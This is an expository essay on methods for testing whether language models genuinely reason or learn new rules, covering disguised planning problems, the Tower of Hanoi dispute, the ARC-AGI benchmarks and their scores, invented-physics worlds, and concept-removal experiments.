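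A rule change can also expose a model whose score stays high when it should fall. Marcel Binz and colleagues made a model called Centaur by training a version of Llama on more than ten million choices by participants in 160 psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they reported that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether the model was using its instructions. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose one particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given in the original experiment.

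One likely explanation is that a participant's earlier choices carry a lot of information about the next one, so a model can predict well without knowing what the task is. The result does not generalise easily to other LLMs, because narrow extra training like Centaur's can make a model worse at following instructions. But it does show why a set of altered problems should include some whose correct answer changes. Otherwise, a system that ignores the question will look perfectly robust.

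### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks using a few permitted actions. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University disguised it by renaming the actions and facts while keeping the logic. In the disguised version, for example, one object might "feast" another. The renaming does not change the difficulty for a conventional planning program, which ignores what the words mean.

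In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary LLM they tested, solved 62.6% of the plain problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% and 52.8%. When random strings of letters replaced the names, it solved 37.3%.

An essay on an online forum, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, called the near-zero scores the strongest evidence that larger models would not overcome the weakness. After o1-preview was tested, the essay's author added a note saying the results should move readers significantly towards thinking LLMs are capable of general reasoning.

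The essay also points out that people would find the random-string version nearly incomprehensible. In an earlier study by the Arizona group, 39 of 50 people (78%) solved a plain Blocksworld problem, but there is no matching figure for the disguised version, so it is unknown how much further the models' scores fall than people's would. The planning program's performance shows that the disguised problem is logically no harder, but it doesn't show that the text is as easy to follow.

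In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the scores of all three LLMs they tested, though less than in earlier studies. These results came within months of the 0.8% score and show that it was not a permanent limit of LLMs, but the names still affect the models more than they would affect a system that used only the logic.

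### Defining a concept and using it

Another way to alter a familiar problem is to keep the concept and change what the model must do with it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to recognise examples, produce them, or edit a passage to fit the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example or make a suitable edit, and they often misclassified examples too.

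GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme when asked. The model evidently had the information it needed but did not use it when it wrote the line.

The researchers argue that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways, which good questions catch. If a model misunderstands concepts in other ways, a correct definition is not the same evidence of understanding that it would be from a person. This seems right, and it explains why a bar exam score is weaker evidence of GPT-4's ability than of a law graduate's. But many economics students can also recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to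 find one, and their failure rate would have to be subtracted from the models'. The study also tested only models from 2024 and early 2025.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most public argument about altered problems began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Apple that included several of the people behind GSM-Symbolic. The team tested reasoning models and ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles that they made larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move.

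Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

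The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for both kinds on large ones. Near this collapse, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm into the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Hanoi almost perfectly but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and seldom appeared in the model's training data.

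Sceptics welcomed the result. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote", given that Herbert Simon had solved the Hanoi puzzle with AI in 1957. The same article acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. This is a large concession, because subtracting the human drop in performance might remove much of the models' drop.

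#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with writing most of it, made three main objections.

Lawsen argued that the models ran out of tokens on the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the models had at most 64,000. He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, but the test counted every failure to do so against the models. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, instead of the solution itself, they wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

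The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the Apple team dropped those puzzles from a revised version of the paper. They replied that the models had mostly failed anyway on puzzles with three pairs, which do have a solution.

Lack of room for the answer does not explain the main result. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens. An early draft of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models wrote out the whole list again after every move. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the figure and argued instead that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may account for some failures, but the Apple team found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, and a decision to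 be brief would not explain an illegal move.

The programs show that the models could produce the right algorithm, which is a different ability from carrying it out. They are also weak evidence of understanding, because the Hanoi program appears in many textbooks and LOOK-UP could return it from a table. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as their reason for not allowing tools.

#### How small errors add up

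There is a simpler explanation for a sharp collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move ruins the solution. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then

P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.9973, or one mistake in about 370 moves, the model succeeds 84% of the time with six disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten. Its reliability on each move stays the same, but a plot of its success rate against the number of disks looks like a sudden loss of ability because every extra disk doubles the number of moves. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues more broadly that the Apple paper passes over mundane explanations like this in favour of the more interesting hypothesis.

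*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disk labels were randomly shuffled, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as in the Apple study, but the decline followed the curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce. The paper concludes that the reasoning itself had not failed.

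Some of the Apple data do not fit this explanation well. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solutions for ten and twelve disks begin with the same moves, so a fixed error rate per move would not predict an earlier failure on the larger puzzle. Something about the larger task made the model worse at the same opening moves. The Apple team also found that removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens did not prevent the collapse, but a model can still make mistakes without that randomness.

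#### The reruns

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

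On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. The boat in those puzzles held four, so one pair could stay aboard and take another pair across on each trip, a simple repeating pattern that solves the 100-pair puzzle in 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work and no such pattern is available. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that a puzzle's size is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Their result also shows that a model can write out nearly 200 correct moves when the pattern is simple, which is further evidence against output length as the cause of the eight-disk failures.

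Newer models can solve harder puzzles before their accuracy collapses. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles it attempted and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the original study. But no model solved the hardest level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Hanoi puzzle.

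The levels in this study are coarse, and four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku. The answer had to be a string of 81 characters and any formatting slip counted as failure, so some of these results may be weak evidence about reasoning. Utsho and colleagues also assume that real reasoning would decline gradually and pattern-matching abruptly. But the formula for accumulating errors in their own paper predicts an abrupt decline for any slightly unreliable solver, whatever its method, so the abruptness has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

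*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models still collapsed on long chains of steps through logical circuits when they had to work without tools. When they could write, run and revise code, their reliability per step stayed much more stable. A forecaster predicting what AI systems will do at work should give more weight to the result with tools, since working systems usually have them. The result without tools is better evidence about the model alone. It shows that the model cannot reliably carry out a long exact procedure in text, but neither can most people who understand the procedure.

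### Why a large drop says more than a small one

*Bhatt Conjectures* (Bhatt, 2025) treats giving the right answer under every logically equivalent wording as necessary but not sufficient for reasoning. Requiring this for every wording is too strict, since hardly anyone could plan with blocks called "aqcjuuehivl8auwt". A weaker version of the claim still holds. A system that understands a problem should rarely show a large excess drop when the problem's details change, but a pattern-matcher can also avoid one. For example, its training data may include similar variants, or its templates may happen to cover the change.

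To take invented numbers, suppose a system that understands has a 90% chance of a small excess drop and a pattern-matcher has a 40% chance. If the two kinds of system are equally likely at first, a small drop raises the probability of understanding to 69%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25. A large drop lowers the probability to 14%, because the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 1 to 6.

Even a large drop shows only that the model's way of solving these problems depends on something it shouldn't. The model may still have part of the general skill, as the above-chance scores in base 9 suggest, and its successor may have more of it. Even this limited conclusion requires the human control and some check that the model took in the change.

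Training on altered problems mainly weakens the evidence that a good score provides. The templates for GSM-Symbolic are public, so a developer can generate as many variants as it likes. If such training raised the pattern-matcher's chance of a small drop from 40% to 80%, the likelihood ratio for a small drop would fall to about 1.1, and the forecaster's estimate would rise only from 50% to 53%. A good score on a well-known altered test in 2026 provides about that little evidence unless the developer can show that its training data contained nothing similar.

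One defence is to train a model on one alteration and test it on another. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 questions that each had one extra clause. It improved slightly on new questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two extra clauses, so it had learned to handle the variant without learning the underlying skill. Improvement on both would have been much better evidence of understanding, as would success on problems with wholly new rules that have no familiar original.

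## Tests that require learning unfamiliar rules

Altered problems are still based on familiar ones. Other tests give a system a task with unfamiliar rules, along with a few examples or some chances to experiment, and measure how well it learns them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought skill at a task was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A Go program may beat every human after millions of practice games and still be unable to play draughts. According to The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

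Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it meets the task, and experience is the practice or data it then gets. Generalising is difficult to the extent that the cases it must handle differ from those it practised on. Without its weights and averages, his formula comes to roughly

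efficiency = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that do certain jobs. No procedure can find those lengths in general, so nobody can calculate the exact figure for a real system. The formula still shows what is wrong with LOOK-UP. If every question is about a time already in its table, the generalisation difficulty and the efficiency are both zero, however many answers are right.

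A practical test can approximate this by making every task new, allowing little experience and requiring very little prior knowledge. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as such a test.

### One puzzle, step by step

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule that turns the input into the output, then draw the output for a new input. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside or outside one another.

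In one of the public training puzzles, numbered 00d62c1b, the first pair looks like this, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

```
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

Two black cells have turned yellow, and several rules would explain the change. The cells that turn yellow might be the two middle cells of the diagonal, every black cell with green on all four sides, or everything enclosed by green.

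The later pairs rule out most of these rules. Yellow appears in other parts of the grid, so the diagonal doesn't matter. It also fills larger areas, where most cells do not have green on all four sides. Some green outlines have a gap, and the black cells behind the gap stay black. The remaining rule is to fill every area that green completely encloses. The solver must then apply it to a larger grid, where a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

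A system could also solve this puzzle with a stored template, since filling an enclosed area is a standard operation in paint programs. Success on one puzzle therefore shows little about whether the system can learn an unfamiliar rule. To test that, the benchmark depends on using a different rule in every puzzle and keeping the test puzzles private.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Early progress came from programs written for the puzzles. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private test by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said that "all intuition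 about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

People also get puzzles wrong. H-ARC, a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, tested people on all 400 public evaluation puzzles and found an average score of about 64%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey of research on the benchmark, takes its human estimates from that study.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to work through several steps, apply rules in sequence, and infer what symbols mean. People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

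ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with the games without instructions that Astra later mastered. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and a player acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The first level is easy and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (actions the human baseline took ÷ actions the system took)²

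A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a cap stops a system from making up for failed levels by being very fast on others.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person might not win them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, excluding people who got stuck.

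The table combines these early results with later scores that ARC Prize lists. The scores come from different private test sets and testing conditions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | – | – |
| 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24% | – |
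| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to almost 100% in less than six months. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* presented that model's score of 7.8% as a sign that AI struggles with "fluid" intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The next model scored almost 100% about two months later.

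#### What the scores cost

Chollet's formula measures experience and leaves out money, but costs also show how differently systems reach a score. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Small specialised systems are far cheaper. The 2025 competition winner reached its 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle. Mithil Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles alone and reported its score and total cost in the paper's title, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short combinations of simple operations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles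 for $0.000035 each.

Nobody would say that either program has general intelligence, so a moderate ARC score can't be strong evidence of it. Vakde also points out that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles occurs in the training puzzles. The evaluation puzzles combine these concepts in new ways, which makes the generalisation easier than "every puzzle is unique" suggests.

### What a high score means

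ARC Prize itself doubts that high scores on the first two versions show the ability it designed them to test. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the working. After millions of such puzzles, a new one may closely resemble something from training even if no one has leaked the private set. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it believes this has happened, whether by design or not. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, writing that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, though it had been given grids of bare numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material, though this doesn't show how it solved any particular puzzle.

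GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap also suggests that the model lacks a general ability to learn new rules, since such an ability should have carried over better, unless something else about the ARC-AGI-3 games lowered its score.

#### Memory and the test software

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the harness, the software that connects a model to the game, had held down GPT-5.6's score. ARC Prize had used its standard harness, the notes-only setup in which Astra later scored 62.7%. When OpenAI preserved hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, GPT-5.6's score tripled. The model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

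ARC Prize had good reasons to be wary of custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke built one after studying some of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in such a result comes from the people who wrote the harness. OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no hints about any game. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

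Preserving a model's reasoning still makes a large difference to its score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with the standard harness, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The 100% score is better evidence of how well the model learns rules, because the 70.3% score also depends on how well it decides what to write down. That is a separate skill, though it matters for long tasks.

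#### Whether models find the intended rule

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the right rule. In the green puzzle, suppose a model turns a black cell yellow whenever there is green somewhere to its left, to its right, above it and below it. This rule works on the first pair and on any closed rectangle, but it can wrongly fill a cell behind a gap.

Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around concepts such as inside and outside, and asked models to state the rule as well as draw the output. When the models received the puzzles as text, some matched people's accuracy, but the best models' rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended concept far less often than people's did. When the models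 received images, their accuracy dropped sharply, although they sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy can therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept when the puzzles are text and understate it when they are images.

The models in that study are from 2025, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. A rule that differs from the designer's may still be a good one. If it keeps giving right answers on new grids that would expose a shortcut, the model has learned something about how the puzzle works, even if no person would have put it that way. Mitchell calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence", according to Quanta Magazine. But in March 2026 she told Benjamin Riley, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she didn't think LLMs yet had the world models that people use to deal with novelty.

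Astra's records from September, however, are evidence that it did more than retrieve finished solutions. While playing, it used its own shorthand to note where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a route-finder, added rules for combat and then for the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The notes alone might not have affected its play, but it used these programs to choose its moves, and it would not have needed to check its predictions if it were only retrieving a finished solution.

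Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. But the score counts only actions in the game itself. Chollet's formula would also count whatever Astra learned from similar games in training, an amount outsiders don't know. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

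People can also build part of the learning process into the software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system, based on an open model, that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and records the confirmed and rejected rules in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics card. It learns each game's rules during play, but Frieder's design supplied the method of guessing, testing and recording, so the score is less informative about what the underlying model would do on its own.

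When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported Chollet's argument that anyone who believes AGI is possible should expect it to solve the benchmark, because ordinary people can. This makes solving the benchmark necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Physics in invented worlds

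Grid games and training material for them are easy to generate in large numbers. A test in another subject can show whether the ability carries over. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of worlds where physics works differently. These models had to discover the changed rule, whereas Wu and colleagues had told theirs what it was, such as base 9.

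Every trial had four stages. In the induction stage, the model read 10 to 12 everyday observations and proposed rules that would explain them all. In the formulation stage, it restated its rules precisely enough for someone else to apply, including where they stop applying. It then used the rules to make predictions about new situations, and finally reviewed its work for mistakes. Each stage ran in a fresh session that received only the final text of earlier stages, so the model could not rely on its earlier hidden reasoning. To pass a trial, the model had to pass induction, formulation and every prediction. Zhang scored the review separately.

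The three worlds were meant to be increasingly difficult:

- In the F = mv world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go.
- The Aristotelian world follows ancient physics. Heavy things fall faster, smoke rises because up is where it belongs, and the heavens obey rules of their own.
- In Decay World, everything measurable shrinks by 1% per second, whether it is the swing of a weight on a spring, the heat of a sealed cup, the speed of a spinning top or the size of an orbit. Friction and other ordinary causes are absent.

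The prompts never named the worlds or their rules, and Zhang banned words such as "inertia", "acceleration" and "energy" that would bring in real physics. The table shows how many trials each model passed.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

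The first two worlds had equal totals, but the models failed in them for different reasons. In the F = mv world, Gemini reverted to the real law, F = ma, in four of its five trials. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, but failed three trials because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If Zhang had not required a tidy list, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. In the Aristotelian world, most failures occurred because the models used modern physics. Claude, for example, predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, although Aristotle held that a vacuum was impossible. Some of the marking was very strict, since a model could fail for mentioning a modern idea even if it did so only to reject it.

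#### The right direction and the wrong size

In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size. The usual mistake was to assume that some hidden energy decayed by 1% per second and calculate everything else from that with ordinary formulas.

One of the observations shows what difference this makes. A weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because

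10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7

In real physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy shrank by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5%, and after 100 seconds it would be

10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.1 cm

A model that made this mistake would correctly say that the swing gets smaller and still be far off.

Zhang concludes that the models' qualitative intuition diverged from their calculations. Their perfect record on direction may be weak evidence that they learned the new rule, because swings die down, tea cools and tops slow in the real world too. A model that had learned nothing about Decay World would often get the direction right. The size of the change is a better test because the invented rule and the real one give different answers. The models applied the new rule correctly 62% of the time on this test, which is too often for systems that only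 recite real physics, but a system that had fully grasped a rule as simple as "lose 1% per second" would do better.

The total of 0 out of 15 exaggerates the failure. Each trial included four numerical predictions, and if each has an independent 62% chance of being right, all four will be right only about 14% of the time. Even with perfect induction and formulation, only about two trials in 15 would have passed. The models also commonly failed at those earlier stages, most often by describing the decay in each area without identifying the single rate that covered all of them.

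The models were also poor at noticing their mistakes. In each world, they failed to report any earlier error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

#### How much weight the study can bear

Each model had only five trials. Six passes out of 15 would be unsurprising if the true pass rate were anywhere between about 20% and 64%, and the difference between Claude's two passes and GPT-5.5's four in the Aristotelian world could easily be chance. Repeated trials with the same observations are also weak evidence of how a model would do in other invented worlds.

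Claude and GPT models judged the answers, and a person settled disagreements only if the two judges differed on more than 25% of the answers in a round. Nothing corrected a mistake that both judges made. Two of the three tested models came from the same families as the judges, and the third, Gemini, did worst in two of the worlds. Gemini's results may reflect its ability rather than the judges' bias, but using judges from other companies or human physicists would remove the doubt. Zhang also found that a judge reliable in one world was not necessarily reliable in another. Zhang's main protection against bias was to fix the prompts and pass criteria before running the trials and to publish the records.

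There is no human comparison either. Physics students might also carry familiar formulas into Decay World, and few would pass every stage without a mistake. The F = mv world is also a weaker test of learning an unfamiliar rule because teachers often discuss its rule as a common misconception about motion, so the models had probably read about it.

The results predate the autumn's models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 passed most Decay World trials, practice on games would seem a much less likely explanation for their success with unfamiliar games. That explanation would seem more likely if they still used real-world formulas in the trials.

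### Learning a new board game

Some people who doubt that current systems are close to AGI have proposed a more familiar kind of test. Someone invents a board game about as complex as chess, explains its rules in writing, and checks whether a model can play it as well as an average person who is also new to it. If the model can't, the sceptics would conclude that its skill at known games came from the vast record of those games.

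ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to trying this, since it compares models with human beginners on games that neither has seen. But players must work out the rules themselves, and they solve puzzles instead of facing an opponent. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), Collins and colleagues described more than 100 new board games to models and people and asked how fair and how fun each would be. Reasoning models' judgements were generally closer to people's than those of ordinary LLMs. This shows some grasp of what a set of rules implies, but it doesn't show that the models could play the games well. Nobody seems to have published the full test, with a chess-like game and a fair match against human beginners.

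The game's inventor would have to keep the rules private until the test, and the human players would need the same instructions and number of practice games as the model. They would also have to play many games, because one result could be luck. If the model won 60 of 100, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the result would suggest an advantage over beginners at that game, but it wouldn't be evidence of an advantage at others.

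A model could also win without learning. Once someone has coded the rules, a conventional program can play a new game fairly well by simulating thousands of random continuations and choosing the move that wins most often. A model allowed to write code could write such a program. That ability would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model had worked out which positions are strong. Examiners could run the match with and without code, and ask the model how a piece's value would change if the board were larger or the piece lost one of its moves.

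It is harder to decide when a game is new enough. Most board games reuse a small number of ideas, such as capturing, blocking and making lines. If the model wins, a sceptic can say that the game was too much like chess, and no one can answer that objection without an agreed measure of how much two games differ. Critics and supporters would have to agree that a particular game was new enough before anyone saw the result.

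### Rule-learning or a large stock of templates

As a rough measure of how new a game is, ARC Prize's designers check whether one program can solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games share too much and one is redundant. Developers could apply the same check to a test game and the most similar games in their training data. As the overlap shrinks, a system that relies on templates should do worse, even when people find the games equally easy, while a system that learns rules should do about equally well.

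How a solver responds to a mistake is informative too. In the green puzzle, one outline with a gap should be enough to make a solver give up a rule that fills the cells behind it. In a game, examiners could change what one key does halfway through a level and count the actions before the player adjusts. A player who understands the game will change the part of their plan that depends on that key and keep the rest. A player following a stored routine is more likely to repeat it or start over. The human control matters here as well, because people can be slow to give up a habit.

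The most direct experiment, which only developers can run, would be to train two copies of a model, one with grid puzzles and simple games in its training data and one without, and give both ARC-AGI-3. If the scores were similar, templates for such games could not explain the result. If the second copy scored close to zero, most of the first copy's skill would have come from practice, and its efficiency in Chollet's sense would be far lower than its action count suggests.

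Even then, the difference between templates and rules is partly one of size. People also bring stored ideas to a puzzle, such as objects, symmetry and enclosure, and Case and Danger's program relies on a small set of them. A template for a whole puzzle helps only with near copies of it, while small ideas that combine freely can help with puzzles nobody has thought of yet. On an ability-based account, a system understands if it can combine such ideas to cover whatever rules people can learn, wherever it got the ideas. Someone who holds a model-based account would still want to know what the system represents when it combines them.

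## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

Researchers can also test whether a model can form a scientific concept by leaving that concept out of its training text. They then give the model the observations that led people to the concept and see whether it arrives at the same idea. If the training text contained no trace of the concept, a model that succeeds cannot be recalling it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, suggested an experiment of this kind when someone in an online discussion asked what an LLM would have to do to make him expect AGI sooner. He proposed training an LLM on text with everything about angular momentum removed but momentum and rotation left in, then giving it some examples and time to think, and asking it questions about the missing concept. By contrast, he would be only mildly impressed if a model learned a category like "red and smaller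 than a microwave" from examples, since that joins two familiar ideas.

For a ball circling on a string, the angular momentum is

L = m × r × v

where m is the ball's mass, r the length of the string and v the ball's speed. L stays the same unless something twists the system. If the ball moves at 2 metres per second on a one-metre string and someone pulls the string in to half a metre, the ball speeds up to 4. A model without the concept could get this answer by working through Newton's laws in tiny steps. But the same quantity also explains skaters, planets and spinning tops, so a good test would include several of these.

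Another participant expected a near-future reasoning model to pass. Given enough suitable problems, it should notice that r × p, a combination of position and momentum, keeps turning up, and then use it in new problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised by that either, and that his example was "very underspecified". Removing everything related to angular momentum might mean removing every later idea that depends on it, and also the cross product, the operation written "×". He looked up the history and found that people had worked on angular momentum in detail well before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. A model that keeps the cross product therefore has a tool that the discoverers lacked. He came to think that most concepts are spread out over intellectual history in this way, which makes them hard to remove cleanly.

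### General relativity from a 1911 library

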